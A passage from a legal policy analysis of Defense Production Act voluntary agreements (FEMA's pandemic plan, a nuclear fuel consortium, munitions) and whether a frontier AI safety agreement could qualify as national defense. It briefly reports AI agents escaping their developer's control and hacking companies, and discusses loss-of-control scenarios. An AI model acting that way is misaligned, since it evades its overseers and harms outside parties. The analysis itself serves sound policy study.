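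A FEMA official chaired each sub-committee, called its meetings, set the agenda and made the decisions. The Justice Department and the FTC could attend, review any proposed action and ask for the data behind it. A representative of either agency who thought an action went beyond the antitrust protection had to warn the sub-committee as soon as the problem came up. FEMA could also ask the Justice Department for a legal opinion. As in the sealift agreement, companies could not use the meetings to negotiate government contracts.

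The plan's least precise provision allowed "other activities" to deal with the virus if FEMA directed them, the antitrust agencies approved them and the sub-committee's members agreed. This let officials respond to unexpected problems. But a company that relied on this provision for something important, such as a joint decision to stop making one type of gown, might have had to persuade a court that the original necessity finding covered the decision.

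FEMA held meetings on December 14, 16 and 18, 2020, soon after it published the plan, but notice of them did not appear in the Federal Register until December 23. Notice of the December 21 meeting appeared ten days after the meeting (Federal Register). FEMA's rules seem to allow notice after the fact only for closed meetings, so outsiders probably had no chance to attend or object beforehand.

### Too late to make much difference

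The voluntary agreement has far fewer documented results than the government's other efforts. GAO counted 73 contracts and orders through September 2021 that companies had to fill ahead of other work, including orders for more than 800 million N95 respirators. The government also paid for 60 projects to expand production, six of them under the DPA. Monthly domestic production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million in March 2020 to 281 million, with help from federal projects and the manufacturers' own investments. As an example of the voluntary agreement's results, GAO listed a plan that helped coordinate distribution.

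By May 2021, domestic manufacturers could make more N95 respirators than the country was estimated to need. FEMA published four of its six plans that month. The protective equipment group met through the spring and sent recommendations to other agencies. The working groups on test kits, drugs and medical devices met between June and August 2021 and found no need to continue, according to FEMA officials. The medical gases group focused on oxygen and planned further meetings that fall.

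FEMA officials told GAO that the longer-term benefits included a list of industry contacts and a way to reach companies quickly, neither of which had existed when the pandemic began. These are useful, but FEMA could presumably have compiled the list without an antitrust defense.

By 2025, FEMA officials and industry representatives had told GAO that the agreement was well-intended but came too late to make a meaningful difference and duplicated other work. The distributors' cooperation under the business review letters may have been part of that other work. This assessment is fairly persuasive because it came partly from the agency that created the agreement, but FEMA had some reason to emphasize the delay, since it was asking Congress to relax the waiting periods.

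Nobody appears to have measured how many masks or tests reached hospitals because of the agreement. GAO consulted FEMA's report to Congress on the agreement for its 2025 review but did not attribute any quantity of supplies to the agreement. GAO's accounts also do not mention FEMA ever declaring exigent circumstances and having competitors divide up deliveries. The Justice Department's notices describe approvals but do not estimate the effects on supply or competition. The agreement may have saved some time or prevented some wasted shipments, but the evidence does not show that it did.

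The poor result was due more to timing than to the agreement's design. The restrictions on data seem sensible, and FEMA might have achieved more if the agreement and the protective equipment plan had been ready in February 2020. AI firms that waited for a serious incident before seeking approval could have the same problem, especially if the harm developed over days rather than months.

### How the agreement ended

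FEMA was still scheduling meetings in the spring of 2022, including two-hour sessions on March 24 and April 7 (Federal Register). The agreement was due to expire on August 17, 2025, unless renewed, but in June 2025 Russell testified that FEMA officials considered it "no longer active".

It is unclear whether FEMA formally terminated the agreement or stopped using it. FEMA does not appear to have announced a renewal, and it had little reason to renew an agreement it already regarded as inactive. The agreement therefore most likely lapsed on August 17, 2025, if FEMA had not already ended it. The end date could matter to a participant that kept coordinating with competitors in the months before August 2025, because the antitrust defense ends with the agreement.

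## Nuclear fuel and munitions since 2025

Only FEMA and the Transportation Department used voluntary agreements between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to GAO. The second Trump administration has since turned to section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. The Energy Department runs a nuclear fuel consortium of more than 90 companies, with the Justice Department's approval. The President made a threat finding for munitions in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced an agreement by early December.

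FEMA created its agreement after hospitals began running short of masks, whereas officials began the two newer efforts while reactors still had fuel and the armed forces still had missiles. The newer efforts are therefore a better guide to what the government will accept as a threat before serious harm occurs.

### The order behind the nuclear consortium

Uranium passes through several kinds of company before it reaches a reactor. Miners dig up the ore and mills concentrate it. A conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas, and an enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that reactors split to release energy. Other plants turn the gas back into a solid (deconversion) and make fuel from it. A reprocessing plant can recover some of the material in spent fuel to make new fuel.

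Each company depends on the others' plans. An enricher does not want to build a plant without customers, and a company designing a new kind of reactor has trouble finding buyers if nobody makes the fuel. Talking could help, but competitors who compare expansion plans may end up agreeing on how much to produce and who will serve which customer.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14302* (May 23, 2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 30 days to start seeking voluntary agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies. The Secretary was to prioritize joint purchases of enriched uranium by companies that had reached certain milestones, such as an approved safety design report or private financing for their fuel. Some of the uranium could also go to naval reactors and nuclear weapons.

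The order also let the department offer forward contracts and purchase guarantees to consortia so that new fuel plants would have customers. This gave companies a commercial reason to take part, which section 708 does not provide. An AI safety agreement would probably need a similar incentive, particularly for a firm ahead of its rivals.

Trump also told the Attorney General and the FTC's chair to take "all necessary and appropriate steps" to help the Secretary form agreements. The Attorney General only had to "consider whether" to make the necessity finding, and so could refuse. But it would be awkward for an Attorney General to help form an agreement on the President's orders and then reject it.

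The Department of Energy treated the order as the President's threat finding. In its August 2025 rule, the department repeated the order's warning that the country relied heavily on foreign sources for uranium, conversion and enrichment. It added that American reactors ran almost entirely on imported uranium concentrate, and that Russia had a monopoly on commercial production of fuel for upcoming advanced reactors. It also cited its own July 2025 report, which projected that the risk of power outages could rise a hundredfold by 2030 as old power plants closed and demand grew, partly because of AI data centers.

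### Seven months to approve the agreement

| Step | Date | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| The President signs the order | May 23, 2025 | 0 |
| The department publishes its rules | August 25, 2025 | 94 |
| The rules take effect | September 24, 2025 | 124 |
| The consortium holds its first meeting | October 23, 2025 | 153 |
| The department publishes a draft agreement | November 17, 2025 | 178 |
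| The comment period closes | November 24, 2025 | 185 |
| The Justice Department publishes its finding on the agreement | December 19, 2025 | 210 |
| The Justice Department publishes its findings on a revised agreement and the plans of action | April 23, 2026 | 335 |

The Energy Department took 67 days longer than FEMA to get its first agreement approved, mostly because it wrote its own rules. If it had adopted FEMA's rules, it would not have had to wait until September 24, although officials presumably used some of that time to prepare. The consortium was first announced publicly on August 22, two months after the President's 30-day deadline, but officials may have met the deadline by consulting the antitrust agencies in private.

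The Justice Department made its finding on December 12, only 18 days after the comment period closed. It had taken 56 days for FEMA's pandemic agreement. The public had one week to comment on the nuclear draft, compared with 17 days for FEMA's.

Industry had earlier opportunities to ask questions. According to the Department of Energy's *Ex Parte Meeting Regarding 10 CFR Part 821*, officials met on September 3 with company representatives who had requested an explanation of the rules. They repeated the session on September 5 because technical problems had disrupted the first. The October meeting was open to the public, but the Department of Energy (2025) held it at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The sponsor of an AI agreement would be wise to hold meetings in a government building, since critics are likely to suspect that the firms are running the process.

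### Members and their plans of action

Membership is free, and any US company in the fuel cycle can apply, even if its ultimate owner is foreign. Companies that use the fuel can apply too, but the Office of Nuclear Energy must approve every member, according to the Department of Energy (2025). In *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance*, Szumowski (2026) names some of the companies that have signed:

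- Fuel companies, including Cameco and Centrus Energy
- Developers of advanced reactors, including Oklo, NuScale Power and NANO Nuclear
- Owners of existing reactors, including Constellation Energy, Vistra and Talen Energy
- Manufacturers and contractors, including BWX Technologies, Mirion Technologies and Amentum

Szumowski's article appears on a site run by VettaFi, which earns fees from an index of nuclear companies. He overstates the protection when he writes that the consortium has secured "direct antitrust immunity".

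The revised agreement groups the work into three plans of action, each with its own committee. The Federal Register notice lists their subcommittees:

| Committee | Subcommittees |
|---|---|
| Material Sufficiency | Mining and milling; conversion; enrichment |
| Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization | Fabrication and deconversion; recycling and reprocessing; reactors |
| Human Mobilization | Workforce development; supply chain; economics and finance |

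Members may discuss almost every part of the industry, including how to expand capacity and manage spent fuel. This breadth makes it harder to predict what a court would consider "within the scope" of a plan. Members of the economics and finance subcommittee need to be particularly careful because a discussion of the cost of building an enrichment plant could easily turn into one about enrichment prices.

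The November 2025 draft limited how members could share information. PolicyRisk's *DOE Eases Up on Nuclear Pact Paperwork for Emergencies* (2025), an automated summary, reports that officials would generally avoid direct exchanges of competitively sensitive data and would combine and anonymize figures where feasible. If three reactor developers each told the department how much fuel they expected to need in 2032, the department could give an enricher the total without revealing any developer's plans. Two enrichers would need much more specific approval to agree on which of them would supply each developer.

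Members also had to pay their own costs and attend at least 75% of scheduled meetings. Those that did not could lose their voting rights or their place in the consortium. An official must still review any recommendation that members vote on, because the section 708 defense requires active supervision. The department revised the agreement before April 2026, so some of these terms may have changed.

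### Approval without published reasons

The Department of Justice gave no detailed reasons for approving the original agreement in December 2025. Its notice repeated the statutory test for necessity and recorded that the Antitrust Division had consulted the FTC's chair. The notices in April 2026 did much the same for the revised agreement and the plans of action. None of the notices identified a less harmful alternative that the division had considered, or attached any conditions.

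The Department of Justice's April announcement, *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary ...*, described the protection as a "limited antitrust defense". It said the division would lead monitoring of the consortium, working with the FTC and the Energy Department. The law already requires monitoring, so this was not a new condition.

The division had some obvious alternatives to consider, such as the government buying more fuel itself, subsidizing more plants or collecting each company's forecasts separately. The Energy Department had argued that $2.72 billion for enrichment and a 2024 law banning Russian uranium imports were "insufficient". This helps explain why the government wanted to do more, but it does not establish that competitors needed to work together.

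These brief notices suggest that an Attorney General does not have to publish much justification for an agreement the President wants. That could make an AI agreement easier to approve, but it gives a sponsor little guidance on which restrictions the Antitrust Division would reject.

The notices on the original and revised agreements also contain a mistake. Each ends by describing a finding about a "plan of action", although the division was reviewing the agreement itself. Each opening summary uses the correct term, so a court would probably excuse the error. Members should still obtain copies of the division's letters in case they have to prove the approval.

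### Weekly meetings and goals for 2033

The consortium's committees held closed meetings in March 2026, and most committees met weekly. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) gives complete dates for 25 committee meetings of an hour or less and for a longer steering committee meeting on March 26. Officials closed the meetings to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

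The department did not publish this notice until April 9. FEMA's rules call for notice of a closed meeting within ten days of the meeting, and the Energy Department based its rules on them. If the same limit applies, the notice was late for 22 of the 25 committee meetings. Outsiders therefore had no timely chance to question the secrecy.

On April 16 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that a public meeting would include commentary on "approved Plans of Action". The Antitrust Division did not approve the plans until the next day. The wording suggests that Energy officials did not expect the division to raise serious objections, though they may simply have expected approval before the meeting.

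The public meeting took place on April 23, when the Department of Energy (2026) launched a campaign called "Nuclear Dominance — 3 by 33". By 2033 the consortium wants to help create a secure, cost-competitive domestic fuel supply and speed up the use of advanced reactors. Its third goal is to explore how the DPA can help with workers, finance and innovation. Members planned to work in 60-day "sprints".

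Closed meetings continued through May, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Holds Secret Nuclear Fuel Talks All Month* (2026). Szumowski reports that the Federal Register published the approved agreement on July 6, more than two months after the Justice Department cleared the revised version. A member relying on the defense for its conduct between those dates would have to show when the revised terms took effect.

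So far the consortium has held meetings and set goals, but it has less to show in additional fuel. Three 60-day sprints could have finished by early December, but the department does not appear to have published their results. A new enrichment plant could not reasonably be expected within months, so a better early test is whether companies have signed purchase contracts that they would not have signed without the consortium.

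### The munitions memorandum

In a memorandum dated June 11, 2026, Trump found that production constraints "may impair the ability" of the United States to make, sustain and expand its supply of munitions, missiles and related equipment. Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial base policy, had pushed for a munitions agreement for nine months before the memorandum became public on June 16. Breaking Defense reported that the timing surprised him.

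The war with Iran had made these constraints more urgent. An April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, found that the campaign might have used more than half of the US inventory of four critical munitions, including Tomahawk missiles, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on June 14 that the stockpiles were "great" and denied that there was a crisis, although he had testified in April that replacing what the military had used could take "months to years". A plaintiff could quote the June statement against a munitions agreement. But Trump's finding was about the industry's capacity to produce more weapons, which could be inadequate even if the present stockpile were large.

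Cadenazzi wanted to use voluntary agreements to present suppliers with "nasty issues in the supply chain" and let them "essentially collude" on solutions. He gave the example of solid rocket motors, which power many missiles. After years of shortages, 10 to 12 companies want to make them. He hoped to bring all the suppliers together and ask how the Pentagon should approach the market. Other topics could include workers, engineering, materials, electronics and certification. Gulf Daily News' *Act to increase US weapons supply invoked* also identifies igniters and guidance systems as bottlenecks.

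Cadenazzi wanted suppliers to discuss worker training, testing methods, and their investment and production plans. He told reporters that companies could not have such conversations unless the Pentagon provided a framework. This is too broad, because companies can often discuss training or testing methods under ordinary antitrust law. The claim is more convincing for investment and production plans.

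The memorandum only started the approval process. By December 5, 2026, 177 days after Trump signed it, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a draft agreement or its own rules. That was not yet unusually slow, since FEMA took 143 days to get its agreement approved and the Energy Department took 210.

The Pentagon gave companies 21 days to send ideas for increasing weapons production. *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not disclosed the companies' plans by September 21. If each company answered separately, the Pentagon could learn a lot without letting competitors coordinate. Before approving a voluntary agreement, the Attorney General would have to explain why such requests were not enough.

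### Finding a threat without declaring an emergency

The nuclear agreement is not a pure example of using section 708 in normal times, because Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. The Energy Department cited that declaration in arguing that it could not wait for public comments before issuing its rules. It based the threat finding, which requires no declared emergency, on the May order about the nuclear industry.

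The munitions memorandum is the clearer precedent because it cites no declared emergency. It also does not mention Iran, even though the war had reduced US stockpiles. Trump described the production problems that might threaten the national defense in only one sentence. The Maritime Administration gave even less explanation in its latest sealift renewal.

Neither document specifies when the threat would end. The Energy Department could argue that it persists as long as the country imports uranium, and the Pentagon could argue the same as long as any important component is scarce. Five-year renewals provide a check, but officials have kept renewing the sealift agreement for decades.

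The President could easily copy the form of the munitions finding for an AI agreement. Describing the threat would be harder, because the danger in both the nuclear and munitions findings is too little production. Executive Order 14302 lists the "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" among the reasons to expand nuclear power. Opponents of a coordinated pause could cite that passage as evidence that the President considered falling behind in AI a security risk.

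Like FEMA's older rules, the Energy Department's rules favor production. Their stated purpose in the online eCFR still includes expanding capacity and supply "beyond levels needed to help provide for the national defense".

### The case for the agreements and the objections

The best argument for the nuclear consortium is that no company can rebuild the fuel supply alone. If miners, enrichers and reactor owners can compare their plans while officials watch, they may find a bottleneck before anyone builds a plant that it would hold up. Mike Goff, then the acting assistant secretary, said in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* that the DPA would help the department act swiftly and "bring all parties to the table". The department did bring many companies together, although the plans of action took 11 months to get approved.

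The argument for munitions is similar. A weapons maker may order more missile bodies without knowing that its competitors have already reserved all the available rocket motors. The Pentagon could use a voluntary agreement to compare the companies' needs and find another supplier. As the customer, it also has an interest in keeping prices down.

*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to subsidize favored industries under an expanding definition of national defense. This criticism applies more directly to the act's loans and purchases than to voluntary agreements, which provide no money by themselves. It has more force for the nuclear consortium because Trump's order also authorized purchase guarantees.

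Established companies may benefit most from those guarantees. The order gives priority to companies that can finance their fuel or have reached technical milestones, conditions a new company may not meet. Attending frequent meetings is also a heavier burden for a small firm. The consortium's open membership reduces the risk of favoring established companies. Its members include young reactor developers as well as large utilities, although a place on a subcommittee is worth less than a government purchase contract.

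Joint purchasing could raise or lower the price of enriched uranium. Reactor owners that negotiate together may force the price down and discourage construction of new enrichment plants. If they instead promise to buy from new domestic plants at a high price, they may pass the cost on to households. Utilities have some reason to resist high fuel prices, but they do not represent every electricity customer. A sponsor could limit both risks by having officials combine demand forecasts while each company negotiates its own contracts, as ship operators do under the sealift agreement.

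For rocket motors, the Pentagon would have to keep competing suppliers from using the discussions to decide who bids for which contracts. It would also have a possible conflict of interest, because the administration's efforts to increase production include a $1 billion investment in L3Harris's rocket motor business. A Pentagon official would chair meetings at which L3Harris's rivals advised the government on how to buy motors, and those rivals might reasonably worry that the Pentagon would favor L3Harris. The Justice Department and FTC officials at those meetings would therefore have to monitor the Pentagon as well as the suppliers.

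## Whether "national defense" covers frontier AI safety

The nuclear fuel and munitions findings described shortages, but a finding for an AI safety agreement would have to describe a product that may do harm. To cover a coordinated pause, the finding would also have to justify supplying less of that product. No sponsor appears to have tried this under section 708 since the Korean War.

Section 708 can cover an AI safety agreement only if AI safety counts as national defense and existing conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. These tests are separate, since a risk could plainly concern national defense and still be too remote to be a direct threat. Section 708 does not generally require the President to have declared an emergency.

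### A definition that reaches beyond the military

Under 50 U.S.C. 4552(14), national defense means "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". The definition also covers "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" and emergency preparedness under title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

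Congress assembled this list over decades. It added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, and homeland security in 2009. Grabow criticizes how presidents have used the expanding definition, but Congress wrote much of it. A company defending an AI agreement could therefore cite the statute's own words without relying on a president's creative reading.

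The same history also supports the other side, because Congress has named new subjects when it wanted the DPA to cover them, and it has not named AI. Senators have proposed adding housing to the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), presumably because they doubted that the current wording covered it. This argument is weaker for AI than for housing, because AI could harm things the definition already lists, much as a flood or a bomb could, and Congress did not list those either.

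### What the 2009 amendment removed

Before 2009, section 708(c)(1) posed another obstacle besides the definition of "national defense". It allowed agreements that would help defend the country through "the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Firms might have described an agreement to test their models as a preparedness program, but they could hardly have claimed that an agreement to release fewer models would expand supply.

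The 2009 amendment replaced this passage with a shorter purpose, "to help provide for the national defense", so an agreement no longer has to increase production. The words "preparedness programs" remain only in the threat finding, where they make the test easier to meet because a threat to either the national defense or its preparedness programs is enough.

A plaintiff would reply that the law is still called the Defense Production Act. Its declaration of policy ties national security to domestic industry's ability to supply materials and services, and Congress did not clearly indicate in 2009 that it wanted rivals to withhold products. But the same declaration covers preparing for "natural or man-caused disasters", and the specific words of a section normally override a general policy statement. The 2009 amendment removed a textual bar to restraint but did not expressly approve restraint.

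### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

| Risk | Most promising part of the definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Critical infrastructure protection | "Protection" may mean securing the target, not limiting the attacker's tools |
| Help with biological weapons | Homeland security | The DPA's description of the term mentions only terrorism |
| Loss of control of a model | Emergency preparedness | The activity must take place under title VI of the Stafford Act |

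The military part of the definition does not help AI firms much. It would cover shared tests of a model that the armed forces run on their own networks, but a chatbot is not a military program just because the Pentagon might buy it. The energy production part does not help much either, even though AI data centers use a great deal of electricity.

Cyberattack is the easiest of the three risks to fit into the definition. The DPA defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health. Power grids and payment networks clearly qualify. If AI firms test whether a model can break into the software that controls a power station, and warn utilities of the results, they are helping to protect infrastructure in the ordinary sense.

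It is harder to argue that the firms protect infrastructure by withholding the model. Preventing an attack protects the target, and a utility may be unable to fix thousands of newly discovered flaws before attackers use them. But if "protection" includes restricting anything that someone could misuse against infrastructure, the same argument could justify an agreement to sell fewer trucks or drones. A sponsor could limit the argument by identifying the systems at risk and the model capability that endangers them.

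The DPA's description of homeland security includes efforts "to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States" and to reduce the damage from them. Checking whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen fits this description well. A laboratory accident or a foreign government's biological weapons program fits less neatly, although the word "includes" leaves room for threats other than terrorism. Emergency preparedness could also cover planning for an outbreak, as it did for FEMA's pandemic agreement.

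In a loss of control, a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. This may involve no terrorist or foreign enemy, so homeland security is an awkward fit. The Stafford Act's definition of a hazard includes a disaster caused by "an accidental or man-caused event". The Act's preparedness measures include research, planning and supporting agreements before the event, which describes much of what AI firms might want to do.

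However, the DPA counts only preparedness activities "conducted pursuant to" title VI, which gives most of its powers to FEMA. The Secretary of Homeland Security or FEMA's Administrator would therefore be a safer sponsor than the Secretary of Commerce for an agreement that relies on preparedness. A Commerce agreement would do better to describe what an uncontrolled model might damage. If the danger is that the model could hack the power grid, the sponsor can rely on critical infrastructure protection, whether or not a human ordered the attack.

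The phrase "any directly related activity" could fill small gaps in the definition. If testing for biological dangers is part of homeland security, for example, then keeping the test methods away from terrorists is directly related. The phrase ends the definition's first sentence, so a court might not apply it to infrastructure protection or emergency preparedness, which are in the second. The word "directly" also makes the phrase a poor basis for slowing all frontier development on the grounds that some later model might be dangerous.

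### A direct threat without a declared emergency

The President must find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat". The conditions must already exist, but the harm can be in the future and uncertain. A finding about cyberattack or loss of control could cite the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July 2026. The companies the agents hacked are probably not critical infrastructure, but the agents might be able to break into systems that are.

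A "direct" threat is harder to establish, especially for biological weapons. A model can explain a laboratory method, but a person still has to obtain the materials, do the work and release the result. A plaintiff could argue that the terrorist poses the direct threat and the model an indirect one. The President could answer that expert help from the model may remove the last serious obstacle. That answer would be much more persuasive if government tests had shown that novices can complete steps with the model that they cannot complete without it.

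Loss of control raises a different problem, because people disagree about whether it could happen at a catastrophic scale. The word "may" allows for some disagreement, but the President must still explain how present conditions could lead to the harm, although past findings have explained very little. A careful AI finding would name the capability, the likely target and the reason the danger could arrive before ordinary regulation does.

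Congress made a declared emergency a condition elsewhere in the DPA, but not in subsection (c)(1). A President can skip certain requirements for Title III loans and purchases during a declared national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would let the government demand priority for its orders only during declared emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also amend section 708, but without adding a similar condition.

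An emergency declaration could still help AI firms use the breach-of-contract defense in subsection (o), which applies only in an emergency. But courts would probably be more suspicious of an emergency declared only to help companies with their contracts than of a well-supported finding made without a declaration.

### Biden's reporting order

The government has come closest to treating frontier AI safety as a DPA matter with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing certain powerful models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, lists the reports' main subjects as training activities, the results of red-team tests (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

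The order covered all three risks discussed above. It defined the models of concern by their potential to help non-experts make biological and other weapons, to enable powerful cyberattacks, or to permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

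President Biden's executive order on AI relied on the DPA's power to gather information, which is in Title VII, the same title as section 708. Both provisions use the same definition of national defense, so the order shows that his administration thought the definition covered frontier AI risks. The order is helpful but limited evidence, because President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 and no court appears to have ruled on whether the DPA supported it.

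The power to gather information also requires less of a connection to defense. A President may question companies to learn whether a threat exists, whereas section 708 requires a finding that threatening conditions already exist. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans criticized even the reporting duties as overreach. A later administration could still use this power to collect evidence for a section 708 finding, if Congress keeps the power in force.

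### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon does not appear to have issued a DPA order against the company.

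Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the President make companies accept and prioritize defense orders. He says the Pentagon might have demanded either the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions or a version retrained to remove its safeguards. The retraining demand would be harder to defend, because the DPA does not clearly let the government force a company to make a product it does not sell.

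That problem would not arise under section 708, where companies choose whether to take part. But a second administration, from the other party, treated frontier AI as covered by the DPA, and that is relevant to section 708 too. Rozenshtein similarly thinks Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. He also notes that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item.

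The threat is much weaker support for a safety agreement, because Hegseth wanted more access to a model and fewer restrictions on its use. Opponents of a coordinated pause could cite it as evidence that the Defense Department sees a shortage of AI as the danger.

It also raises a question about what "voluntary" means. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that merely having a possible power can give the government enough leverage to get its way "through consultation without invoking the law." Suppose an official told AI firms to join a safety agreement or face Title I orders. The firms could still argue that the President initiated the agreement, as their antitrust defense requires, but a plaintiff could argue that they didn't join voluntarily. Section 708 does not define "voluntary," so a sponsor would be wise to keep Title I orders separate from any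 negotiations over a voluntary agreement.

### How closely a court would look

A judge would probably treat the meaning of "national defense" differently from the President's judgment about a threat.

The government would have a good chance of winning on whether there is a threat. Judges rarely have the information or confidence to contradict a President about a security danger, and "may pose" calls for a prediction. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to examine closely whether the President's security reasons for restricting entry to the country were persuasive. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases, went further and held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion.

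These precedents are an imperfect match because presidents have unusually wide powers over the borders and military bases, whereas an AI agreement would affect commercial products at home. Courts also read antitrust exemptions narrowly, as the Supreme Court explained in *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982).

Courts would defer less to the government on the definition of "national defense." Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what an unclear statute means and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading, though they may give weight to one that officials have held consistently. Officials have long applied the DPA to homeland security and disasters, but they have no such record on AI safety.

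Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress when the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used this doctrine against the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. A plaintiff could argue that Congress would not have put the power to slow a major industry in a section about defense agreements.

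The government has two decent replies. The tariff dispute was about whether an emergency statute allowed tariffs at all, whereas section 708 expressly allows agreements between competitors and provides an antitrust defense for them. Joining is also voluntary. But customers have no choice, and they would lose federal and state antitrust claims over an agreement that might affect much of the economy. The doctrine probably would not endanger a narrow program of security tests, but it could seriously hinder an industry-wide slowdown.

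### Who could challenge a finding, and when

A court would normally dismiss a lawsuit filed on the day the President made a threat finding, because almost nobody would have a concrete injury yet. The finding only permits officials to begin consulting industry, so it would not yet have delayed a product or excluded a competitor.

Once the government approves an agreement, a small developer disadvantaged by its terms, or a business whose supplier withholds a model, might be able to show an injury. It could sue the sponsor and the Attorney General under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows courts to set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures, but not from its chapter on judicial review.

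The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a presidential finding is better protected from direct challenge than one by a secretary or by the Maritime Administrator, who made the finding for sealift. A challenger could still attack the sponsor's certification, which has to connect the agreement to the purpose in subsection (c)(1).

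The more worrying challenge for the firms would come later, in an antitrust suit. They would have to prove that the government approved the agreement in accordance with section 708. Subscribers or a state attorney general could argue that the approval was invalid because the agreement did not concern national defense or because no direct threat existed. If the court agreed, the firms could lose their antitrust defense for years of cooperation that the government had encouraged.

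A court might decline to reopen the President's factual judgment in a suit between private parties, but it would be less likely to avoid the legal question. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a trial court in a private suit to decide for itself whether an agency had read a statute correctly, even though another law sent direct challenges to the appeals courts.

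AI firms cannot remove this risk, but they can reduce it by asking for a detailed finding that rests on more than one part of the definition. If a court considered loss of control too speculative, the agreement could still be justified by the threat of cyberattack alone, provided its terms addressed cyberattack.

### A permanent section with temporary definitions

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service lists four exceptions: sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of title 50. These include the voluntary agreement provision, section 708 of the act (codified as section 4558), but not the definitions in section 4552. If Congress let the rest of the act lapse, the President could still form voluntary agreements for the "national defense", but the DPA would no longer define the term.

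Recent extensions have been short:

| Law | Date | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 115-232 | 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Public Law 119-37 | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Public Law 119-60 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The most recent extension is in section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the bill into law on September 2, after it passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of December 5, 2026, the temporary provisions had six days left, and Congress did not appear to have extended them again.

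The act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and was not restored until the President signed Public Law 119-37 on November 12 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). The service counts only one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times, so a long lapse seems unlikely, but a short one is quite possible.

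The Energy Department's nuclear fuel consortium first met during the 2025 lapse, when the definitions were not in force, and the Justice Department later approved the agreement. Officials evidently believed that section 708 still worked, but nobody appears to have tested this in court.

It is also unclear whether the November law filled the gap retroactively. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes the law as moving the expiry date from September 30, 2025, to January 30, 2026. That could mean the definitions applied during the gap, but the service also counts October and November as a lapse.

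If the definitions expired again, firms could argue that Congress must have meant "national defense" to keep its meaning, because it made section 708 permanent and that section uses the term. This seems the more sensible reading, since otherwise the scope of a five-year agreement could change every time Congress missed a deadline.

A plaintiff would argue that an expired definition has no force and that the court should use the ordinary meaning of "national defense." That meaning might still be fairly broad. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), an espionage case, the Supreme Court called national defense "a generic concept of broad connotations" that covered the armed forces and related preparedness. Protection against a cyberattack by a foreign military would easily qualify, but protection against an accident at an AI company might not, because the case for including it depends more on the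 DPA's special definition.

A sponsor could limit the problem by completing the threat finding and the approvals while the definitions are in force. The finding could also explain why the danger would count as a defense matter in the ordinary sense. This would not help much with the renewal after five years, which might fall during another lapse.

### What the 2026 bill would change

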